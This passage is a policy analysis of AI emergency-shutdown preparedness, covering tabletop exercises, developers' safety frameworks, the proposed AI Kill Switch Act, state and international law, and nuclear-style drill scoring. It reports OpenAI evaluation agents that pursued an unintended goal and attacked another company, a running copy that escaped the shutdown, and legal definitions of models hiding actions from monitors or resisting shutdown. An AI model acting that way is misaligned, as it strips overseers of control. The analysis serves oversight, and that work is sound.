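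Attribution also matters in an AI shutdown because the agent's owner usually has the most precise way to shut it down. In July 2026, Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. RAND's players asked for a reliable way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, but mainly to choose a diplomatic and military response.

The players disagreed about how much to switch off. In every run, at least some argued the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during the crisis. A shutdown order would then have to spare the defenders' models, which might run in the same data centres as the agents. In two runs, the players also discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed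 for the recovery.

#### How far to trust the findings

The most useful findings concern gaps in US preparedness. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Analysts playing officials might not have heard of an existing plan, but in the run made up entirely of officials, players also judged the government's ability to shut down such systems to be poor. Colgan and colleagues' later study of the law on cutting power supported these findings.

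Other findings depend more on the scenario. Many players said that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, but in RAND's scenario the agents were already everywhere. Four groups reached similar conclusions, so the result didn't depend on one unusual group, but all four had responded to essentially the same scenario.

RAND had also written the second turn in advance, so the agents spread even if a group had recommended a fast, well-aimed shutdown in the first. Groups therefore couldn't learn whether their choices would have worked. Players were probably also less uncertain about the attacker than they would be in reality, because the name of the series, "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task), gave them good reason to suspect an AI.

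The notetakers recorded what players asked for and what their discussion implied they needed. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the people who built the exercise. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to attribute the attack quickly or a finished playbook to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four would be closer to an experiment, since it could show whether having the missing capability would have changed players' choices.

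### Loss of control in Washington and a misused model in Europe

A smaller exercise began with a possible loss of control at an AI developer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, ran it on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes participants playing the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about the developer, then signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence.

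The teams had to judge whether the intelligence was true, what response would be proportionate, and how to contain the system. The institute published very little about what they decided. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all. He is probably right that no plan could cover the whole crisis, including the spies and rival powers, but a plan for stopping one developer's model can be much shorter because it doesn't need to anticipate why someone wants the model stopped.

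The main government exercises of 2026 with published findings took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed them together. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

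This gave the players a reason to hesitate that RAND's American players hadn't faced, because acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of their own and damaging a national asset. A government in that position may weigh its own embarrassment when deciding whether to shut down a model, which would make it less likely to act on the same danger to the public. The players also couldn't independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

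Participants lost time even earlier because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they debated whether the attacks amounted to one instead of responding. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already identified the lack of clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They urged developers to write escalation procedures and test them in regular training exercises.

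The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. Before that, the Cabinet could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict or withdraw its model. With the rival available, the criminals would have had a substitute even if FlowGPT had been shut down completely. Playing both turns could keep participants from either relying too much on off switches or dismissing them as pointless.

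### Games about races and strategy

Two well-known games cover much longer periods. One is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players use cards and dice and represent the United States, China and leading AI companies as they compete to build more powerful systems. The games have supported the concern that a race pushes developers to adopt unsafe technology. The facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play.

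The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a game that can last six hours or more. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI, at first mostly by rolling dice, and notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. In one version, a highly competent US government leads an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily when one group played it. In another, China leads the pause, and the AI systems won easily, partly because China had less leverage over the other players. A single play of each version isn't enough to show which policy would work.

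Neither game is much use for practising an emergency shutdown. Each 30-minute round of the AI Futures game represents a few months. If a round covers three months, the nine hours of Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown would pass in about seven seconds.

### What companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too, but say little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises", in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment.

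The planning in Curi's account focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and starts after the harm has happened, when the company has already either stopped its system or failed to. The same companies may run technical shutdown drills that they keep private. A developer has little reason to publish a drill in which its off switch failed, whereas a research organisation publishes exercises to influence policy. The public record therefore probably overrepresents government discussions relative to engineering tests.

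### Which steps the exercises reached

The table shows which steps of the shutdown chain participants discussed, according to the organisers' accounts. A dash means the organisers did not mention any discussion of that step.

| Exercise | Notice | Decide | Switch off | Confirm | Cope without the system | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 (two sessions) | Passing warnings between organisations | Companies' response procedures | – | – | Resilience, in general terms | – |
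| Robot Insurgency, 2025 (four) | Who was behind the attack | What to advise the president | Which machines to stop, and with whose help | – | Backups for finance, food and health care | Resetting infrastructure from backups |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 (one) | Whether the intelligence was true | What response was proportionate | Ways to contain the system | – | – | – |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France, 2026 (three) | When attacks become a national crisis | Whether to act against a national champion | Restricting access to the model | – | – | – |
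| Intelligence Rising and AI Futures games | – | Whether to race or pause | – | – | – | – |

Apart from the two strategy games, there were ten known sessions. In eight of them, players deliberated in the role of governments. In the other two, officials and companies mainly discussed how to share information. No one in any of the ten sessions operated a real shutdown switch or measured how long a shutdown would take.

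The empty column for confirming a shutdown is the most worrying, given OpenAI's trouble finding its last running copy. It is empty because a player in a discussion can say "we shut it down" and move on, and only a search of real machines would show that a copy was still running. The restart column is nearly empty. RAND's players talked about recovering the infrastructure that the agents had attacked, which is different from deciding when an AI model is safe to turn on again.

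Neither the CISA nor the RAND exercise had officials and developers focus on a shutdown together. CISA brought both groups together but had them concentrate on sharing information. RAND's players discussed shutdowns at length, but they came from government and research organisations, so none of them would have had to carry out the order. A tabletop exercise could closely reproduce a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the government in June 2026 if people from both sides attended.

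### The case for tabletops and the case against

Tabletop exercises take little time and are safe. The four runs of Robot Insurgency took about 100 hours of players' time in total, whereas taking an AI system away from a department of 100 people for one working day would disrupt 800 hours of work. Tabletops also let people rehearse actions that nobody can practise for real, such as disconnecting the country's water plants, without harming anyone. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay defending the format, adds that small charities and start-ups can now use a tool that once belonged to armed forces and policy elites, and that playing another party's role uncovers blind spots.

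Tabletop exercises are particularly good at exposing unclear authority. Officials may each assume for years that someone else has a list of vulnerable machines or the right to declare a crisis, and a two-hour exercise can be enough to reveal that nobody does. This kind of finding doesn't depend on a realistic scenario, because anyone can check it afterward.

*Rehearsing the Future* also says tabletops build a kind of muscle memory for judgement under pressure. This is much harder to believe about a single session. The pilots who benefited from varied practice experienced the consequences of every run, while RAND's players made two sets of recommendations and never saw what effect either set would have had.

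Sean Lawson, a critic of how cybersecurity policy is debated, mainly objects to the organisers' control of the story. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that the debate has followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts treat catastrophe as inevitable, assume the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only afterwards. News reports then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, although many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

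Lawson's objection is a good reason not to use an exercise as a forecast. RAND emphasised loss of control because people often describe the possible harm as very large, and said it was unclear how the risk might appear. The scenario is no more likely because four groups took it seriously. The objection is weaker against the missing list of machines, because a government would also need that list after an ordinary cyberattack.

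The lack of measurement is a more serious weakness for anyone preparing a shutdown. None of the organisers published a time, a score or a comparison with an earlier session, so nobody can tell whether a group that played twice would do better. Part of this is easy to fix. When players say they would isolate a data centre, the facilitator can ask whom they would call, dial the number, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can do it.

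## What developers' plans and laws require

A company is more likely to practise shutdowns if somebody can hold it to a promise or a legal duty to do so. Policies and laws differ in whether they require a developer to be able to stop a running model, to rehearse the stop, and to show the result to anyone outside the company. Few require more than the ability to stop, and some don't require even that. A developer can meet a requirement to have an off switch even if the switch no longer works, as long as nobody tests it.

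### Developers' own policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies have published one. These policies mainly cover what a developer must check and protect before releasing a more capable model, and contain much less about stopping a model that is already running.

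OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for "safety drills" at least once a year so that staff could practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies. It also mentioned testing those responses against the pressures of the company's business and culture. The version that replaced the draft in April 2025 left out the drills. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that the company still holds preparedness exercises, but no published commitment now requires it to.

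Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a similar promise. The company would write procedures for several emergencies, including a severe jailbreak that forced it to restrict access to a deployed model, and run exercises on them, but the policy set no schedule for the exercises. An outside reviewer was to check about once a year whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, so someone outside the company might have learned that an exercise took place, though probably not how it went.

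Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, outlines the safeguards the company plans for each dangerous capability. They include classifiers, monitoring, central logs of AI development and outside review, but neither an emergency shutdown nor a rehearsal of one. Anthropic may not have given up its exercises, because the earlier promise was among the policy's governance commitments, and the company describes the new ones as "similar to those in our previous RSP".

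The rewritten policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The reason given is that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. That is a serious argument about pausing development, but it hardly applies to drills, because practising a shutdown on a retired model doesn't let a competitor get ahead. Anthropic also now publishes Risk Reports on its models and their safeguards, which would be a natural place to state when it last tested a full stop and how long the stop took.

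Among the other large developers, xAI came closest to promising an emergency shutdown. Its August 2025 framework commits it to temporarily shutting a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Microsoft's 2025 framework commits it to pausing development and deployment when it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. None of these passages commits a company to rehearsing a shutdown or pause beforehand.

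### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public plan is OpenAI's, which came out of an accident in July. In its August 2026 technical report, the company committed to adding a protocol for misaligned models (models that pursue something their developer didn't intend) to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will set severity levels for OpenAI's new triggers. It will also name the teams that must take part, because the July incident didn't fit neatly into either safety or security and needed specialists from both.

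OpenAI also promised to clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve the restart. If it had settled these rights in June, the on-call staff who advised against stopping the run would at least have known whether the decision was theirs. OpenAI's published list of these rights does not include confirming that every copy has stopped, even though the company had missed a running checkpoint a few weeks earlier.

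A new OpenAI tool is meant to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. It would have made the first stop on 19 July easier. It might not have found the last checkpoint, because staff had to search for everything running on one family of models, and OpenAI doesn't list model family among the tool's categories. The tool covers only evaluations, so it wouldn't help shut down a product that customers are using.

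None of the four parts of the new protocol is a drill. The report's security plan includes regular automated testing, which can find weaknesses in a model's containment but can't show whether a tired engineer would end the run. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, and had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assess how the models had behaved. Those reviews covered what went wrong in July, but a company that wanted outside evidence about its next shutdown would have to let outsiders watch a rehearsal.

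OpenAI could reasonably answer that a drill of the halting tool would have been premature because it was still building these controls. But once decision rights are written down, staff can rehearse them with a telephone and a list of names.

### What outside grades measure

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, which assesses AI developers' safety practices, graded five developers from 0 to 5 on each of six practices. They averaged 1.2 on having a containment plan, which describes how a company would regain control of a model that had escaped it. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) points out that widely repeated reports presented the containment scores as the overall results, and so placed Anthropic near the bottom when it had tied for first overall.

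| Developer | Overall grade | Containment plan | Average of the other five practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 0 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.50 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Google | 1.50 | 2 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 0.83 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Meta | 0.67 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the overall grade is a plain average of the six scores. The grades are consistent with this, since multiplying each by six gives a whole number.

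Anthropic got a zero even though it had withdrawn two models from every user in one evening two months earlier. According to Digital Matters, the criticism was that Anthropic's August risk report didn't mention limiting deployment as a response to a misaligned model. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* reports that OpenAI got its 3 mostly because it had actually paused workloads after an accident and described how it did so.

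Guidelight assessed only published material and acknowledged that a low score might reflect missing documents rather than missing controls. Several companies replied that they had measures they hadn't disclosed. According to ZURB, a lawyer offered another reason for their silence, which is that customers or regulators can accuse a company of deceptive marketing if it makes a very specific promise and breaks it. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that a developer without a public plan is "winging it". That goes further than the evidence, because a company can have a good plan it hasn't published. But the companies are asking outsiders to take a great deal on trust. A developer could publish the date and duration of its last full test without telling an attacker much.

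The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, ranked developers quite differently. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) scored them on whether they had defined how staff should escalate an incident. Anthropic and xAI got 75%, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. Anthropic shared first place for escalation in July 2025 and last place for containment 13 months later, while Google was last for escalation and second for containment. Policies changed in between, but the rankings more likely differ because the assessors were looking for different passages. A rule about whom to telephone can get full marks for escalation but none for containment if it doesn't cover what happens after the call.

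In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reported finding no public control plan for either Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with provisions on loss of control, which its panel counted among several constructive but "entirely inadequate" attempts. A month later, Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had any containment plan. Both can be right, since a policy may name a danger without describing what staff would do about it.

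*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%. The commitments were so vague that it was hard to judge whether a planned response would be adequate, or whether the company had later done what it promised. A drill requirement would reduce this problem, because it is clear whether a company stopped the model on a given day.

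### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would make an off switch compulsory. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked another company (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the text was not a response to it.

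#### Who must be able to stop what

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers models that would take more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a model, or a system built on it, to others through an API or hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that resells a developer's model could therefore have its own duty to stop it, which would help close the gap between the developer's off switch and its partners'. A bank that runs an agent only for its own use would have no such duty.

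Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cyber agency CISA, would have to require these companies to maintain four abilities: stopping the model from computing, cutting off all users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the model down. DHS would only have to consider requiring the milder, graduated steps. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown, due 180 days after enactment.

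#### No duty to test

The text does not require companies to rehearse. DHS could try to add drills when it writes the rule, or recommend them in the voluntary standards. It could also subpoena any test records a company has.

One clause weakens the incentive to test. If a technical defect puts a company in breach, it doesn't count as a violation as long as the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a switch broke in January. A company that finds the fault in a March drill has until April to repair it, while a company that never tests may find it during an emergency in November and have until December. The clause sensibly protects companies that look for faults and repair them, but it protects those that don't look almost as well. It would reward testing if the 30 days were available only to companies that had tested the switch within the past year.

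The bill also makes drills easier by exempting "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its incident-reporting rule. Companies must report incidents within 15 days, including any in which a model interferes with an instruction to shut down, but staff could simulate such an incident in a drill without having to report it as real.

#### When the government could order a stop

DHS could order a company to act once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Others count even if they cause no damage, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend.

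The two shutdowns of summer 2026 show why these definitions matter. A jailbreak that hasn't yet led to large losses doesn't fit any of them, so the bill would apparently not have authorised the June order against Fable 5, and officials would still have had to use export controls. The July case is less clear because OpenAI's agents pursued an unintended goal and attacked a real company, but did so during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption for structured testing applied, and DHS could answer that testing stops being structured when the agents leave the test environment. It would be better to settle that question in advance than during an attack.

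#### What happens after an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". DHS would then have to verify the stop itself through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence. This verification is the bill's strongest safeguard against leftover copies. Under such an order, DHS would have had to check OpenAI's reports in July 2026 that all workloads had stopped, though an inspector without a list of copies could have missed the same checkpoint.

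The verification comes only after a real order, so an inspector might first visit a company during an emergency. Until then, DHS would have no routine occasion to check whether the company's switch works.

A company could petition DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to stop the model in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and the petition would count as refused if it didn't. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would therefore have to stop first and argue afterwards, whereas on 12 June Anthropic and the government argued for more than four hours before any written order arrived. Under the stopping rule, stopping first is right when a needless stop would do little harm compared with what could happen if the model kept running. That is harder to defend for a model that hospitals rely on, because patients could die during a five-day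 wait. Under the bill, DHS is meant to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, and an order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't require an estimate of what the order would disrupt.

The bill also has no procedure for restarting a system. It sets no expiry date for orders and does not specify what evidence would be enough to lift one. Fable's return in 2026 took 19 days of negotiation, and under the bill the next company would also have to negotiate.

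#### Penalties and secrecy

DHS could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it breached the provisions on orders and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, the higher fine could reach 4% of its annual revenue from the model every day, which would soon be ruinous. A much larger company might lose more than $20 million a day by taking its main model offline, in which case paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The government could then ask a court to intervene, but that takes time.

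DHS would have to tell Congress about each order, the incident that prompted it and the company involved. Any non-public information that a company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. A good argument for this secrecy is that companies will report a failed test more candidly if competitors can't read about it. But customers deciding how far to rely on a model could not learn whether its shutdown switch had ever worked.

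Two weeks after introducing the bill, Rep. Ted Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year, citing the attacks by OpenAI's agents (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

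SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that voluntarily wrote a yearly shutdown drill into its framework would therefore have to hold one. This also gives every company a reason to leave the drill out, since vague commitments carry no such penalty. The legal caution that ZURB describes is therefore predictable.

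Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Anyone who judges the company's emergency planning only by its best-known policy could miss what it has legally bound itself to do.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which follows SB 53 closely and takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In OpenAI's July shutdown, a 15-day report, counted from the alert of 19 July, would have been due on 3 August, five days after staff found the last checkpoint. A 72-hour report would have been due on 22 July, when that checkpoint was still running and state officials could have asked about the shutdown before it was complete.

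Neither deadline applies if the incident falls outside the definition. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in July, and the agents were in an evaluation, though it was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

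In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed before it passed. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The monitoring requirement would have covered the circumstances of OpenAI's own accident. Digital Matters suggests that OpenAI may have learned from the incident or may have wanted to shape the rule before someone less friendly wrote it. Better monitoring would improve the first step of a shutdown, but the remaining steps would still be left to the company.

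### The European Union and China

Once the European Union's AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design those systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The rules cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because the engineer in the Friday evening example lacked it. But the button stops only one system at one deployer, and training someone to use it need not include pressing it on a working system.

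Developers of the general-purpose models underneath such systems can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signatories agree to take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks become unacceptable. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also give the AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The code's provisions on incidents cover tracing, documenting and reporting, and a company can meet them without practising a withdrawal. The Act itself also lets the European Commission require a provider to withdraw a model, and a company that had never practised would then be doing so for the first time.

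*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that China's general law on emergencies divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. China has used these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks, and TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has adopted the same structure for AI.

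These phases cover more of the shutdown chain than most AI policies do because they include recovery from the start. Under the underlying law, enterprises are already expected to hold necessary emergency drills as their local government requires. This is the closest any of these systems comes to a duty to rehearse, but it is general enough that a company might satisfy it with a fire drill. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that much of the technical work of applying the framework to AI remains to be done.

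| Law or code | Must the company be able to stop a running model? | Must it rehearse? | What must outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest commercial models | No | DHS verifies a stop, but only after ordering one |
| California's SB 53 | Not expressly | Only if its own framework promises it | The public sees the framework and the state receives incident reports |
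| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for the system at each deployer | No, though overseers need training | Depends on the kind of system |
| EU code of practice | Implied, since it may have to withdraw a model | No | The AI Office receives frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| China's emergency law | Not expressly | Yes, for emergencies in general | Depends on the local government |

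### Whether the law should require a drill

Requiring AI developers to rehearse a shutdown would not be unusual. Nuclear operators must hold emergency exercises, and Digital Matters notes that the hosting companies and payment processors used by AI developers' customers must meet incident-response rules with fixed deadlines and annual tests. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires companies to test their response plan at least once every 12 months. A payment processor may therefore have a stricter duty to rehearse than the developer of an AI model used by hundreds of millions of people.

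The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because stolen card numbers are a familiar problem and auditors know roughly what a competent response looks like. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* points out that no public standard describes what should follow an AI incident, who is accountable or how outsiders verify the findings. A law written now might lock in a poor kind of drill for years. Companies would also have a strong incentive to choose the easiest exercise that qualified and announce it well ahead to make sure they passed.

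These objections to a detailed legal scenario are good, but they are much weaker against a minimal duty to stop one complete model version once a year, including its copies on partners' clouds, and to tell the regulator how long it took and what kept running. Lawmakers could require this without agreeing on how an AI emergency will unfold. Even an easy test would reveal a telephone number that no longer works or a region that the company forgot to include. It would not show whether the company would decide to stop in time, and a regulator would be wrong to treat a pass as proof that it would.

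Under SB 53, a developer that promises an annual drill takes on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer plans avoid. Requiring every large developer to hold one would also remove that disadvantage.

The industry might introduce shutdown checks before the law requires them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body for AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed the idea in July 2026, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. The new body would test advanced models before deployment. Its inspectors could also ask for a demonstration of the off switch then, when no customer yet depends on the model and turning it off would cause almost no disruption.

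## Designing and scoring a shutdown drill

American nuclear plants have the most developed rules for emergency exercises. Their staff have a time limit for declaring an emergency, federal inspectors watch the exercises, and the public can look up each plant's score. An AI developer could copy much of this if it also learns from the score's weaknesses.

### Exercises at American nuclear plants

The US federal rule on emergency planning, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026, requires each nuclear plant to exercise its emergency plan every two years. State and local authorities exercise theirs equally often. The interval was one year until utilities pressed for a longer one, and the Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1992. Between exercises, plants must hold smaller drills, in which instructors may coach the staff and let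 them solve problems themselves.

Plant staff must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of when control room readings exceed a preset limit, even if nobody has read the alarm. They may not use this time as a "grace period" to repair the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. After the declaration, they have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments.

At a nuclear plant, declaring an emergency is separate from shutting down the reactor, which usually happens automatically within seconds. The declaration brings in more people and starts the emergency plan. AI developers should also separate the two. Waking a few colleagues is much less disruptive than stopping a service, so an engineer can justify declaring an emergency on much weaker evidence.

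Nuclear plants have to vary their exercise scenarios over an eight-year cycle. One scenario must involve an armed attack, another must start at or quickly reach one of the two most serious emergency levels, and another must involve little or no release of radiation. The mild scenario keeps staff from assuming that every exercise ends in an evacuation. AI developers could vary their drills too. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as agents that interact too fast for people to follow, from systems that work against their operators. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, step-by-step escalation against a hostile system, so practising for one is poor preparation for the other.

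A separate federal rule for uranium enrichment plants, reproduced by FindLaw, requires organisers to keep the scenario from most participants. People who aren't responsible for carrying out the plan must critique the exercise. At power plants, NRC inspectors learn the scenario beforehand, then watch the exercise and the staff's critique of their own performance. If the exercise doesn't show that the plan works, the plant must hold another. It must also correct every weakness a critique identifies.

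#### How the score works

The NRC also tracks an indicator called Drill/Exercise Performance. Assessors count "opportunities", which are occasions when staff have to classify an emergency, notify the authorities, or recommend a protective action such as evacuation. The score is a simple percentage:

score = opportunities handled accurately and on time / all opportunities

Real emergencies count along with drills, and according to the NRC a plant can't remove an opportunity because its staff did badly.

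The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) estimates that a plant with one reactor has about 60 opportunities a year: 25 classifications, 25 notifications, 5 recommendations, and 5 notifications of those recommendations. The score covers two years, or about 120 opportunities. At 90% or above, the NRC leaves the plant to correct its own problems. Below 90%, it increases its oversight, and below 70%, it gets involved in the corrections.

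The 90% threshold has a weak basis, as the NRC admits. Its staff read inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and, counting anything the inspectors hadn't criticised as a success, estimated that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They then took the square root of the average success rate, called the result (9.7 percentage points) the normal variation, subtracted it from 96%, and rounded up to 90%.

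The usual formula gives a much smaller variation. For 120 independent opportunities and a 96% success rate, the standard deviation is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 120), or about 1.8 percentage points. A plant that scores 90% is therefore well outside the normal range, and it fails two and a half times as often as the average plant did. The calculation doesn't support the threshold, although the experts who chose it considered it a high standard and it may still be sensible.

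#### What the score misses

An average can hide the most important failures. Suppose that over two years a plant's staff get everything right except their ten recommendations for moving people out of danger, all of which are wrong. They still score 110 out of 120, or 92%, and the NRC leaves them to correct the problem themselves.

A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. If staff handle 105 of 120 opportunities correctly, they score 87.5%. Forty more successes bring them to 145 out of 160, or 90.6%, even if nobody has fixed the cause of the original 15 failures. The NRC considered limiting the number of drills that count, but decided against it because it wanted struggling plants to practise more. That is reasonable as long as the extra drills are as hard as the ones staff failed.

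The score doesn't show who took part, either. According to the NRC, the same few people could take part every year after being coached through "numerous 'dress rehearsals'". The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills, with a threshold of 80%. Some of its inspectors thought this threshold was too lenient to be meaningful.

NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft from the nuclear industry's trade association, instead counts how many times staff failed to meet an objective over two years. Zero or one failure is rated green, and two or more are rated yellow. Extra successes no longer cancel a failure, but every extra drill is another chance to fail, so a plant with a clean record has a reason to hold as few drills as possible. A developer can avoid both problems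 by fixing the number of drills in advance and reporting each objective separately.

### A worked example

The payment agent in the Friday evening example has 2,000 customers, of whom 1,400 use the developer's own interface, 400 use cloud company A and 200 use cloud company B. The drill is meant to find out whether the people on call at night can stop one version of the agent everywhere, and prove they have, within 85 minutes of the first valid warning.

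The 85 minutes consist of 15 to declare an emergency, 10 to order the stop, 30 to carry it out and 30 to confirm it. At one payment a minute per customer, 110,000 payments go through during the first three steps.

#### Preparation

The organisers recruit 40 customers who agree to lose the service for a few hours: 24 on the developer's own interface, 10 on cloud A and 6 on cloud B. They move these customers to separately labelled copies of the agent. The stop command works as usual, but during the drill it reaches only the labelled copies, so a mistake can't cut off the other 1,960 customers. The exercise director can lift that restriction at once if a real emergency begins.

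The evening before the drill, the organisers start another copy on an old test cluster, under the name of an unrelated project. It has no tools, customer data or internet access. Once a minute it answers the same arithmetic question and logs the time, and it is set to shut itself down at noon. This copy imitates the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026. A dormant copy, which answers nothing, would be harder to find, and the organisers could use one in a later drill.

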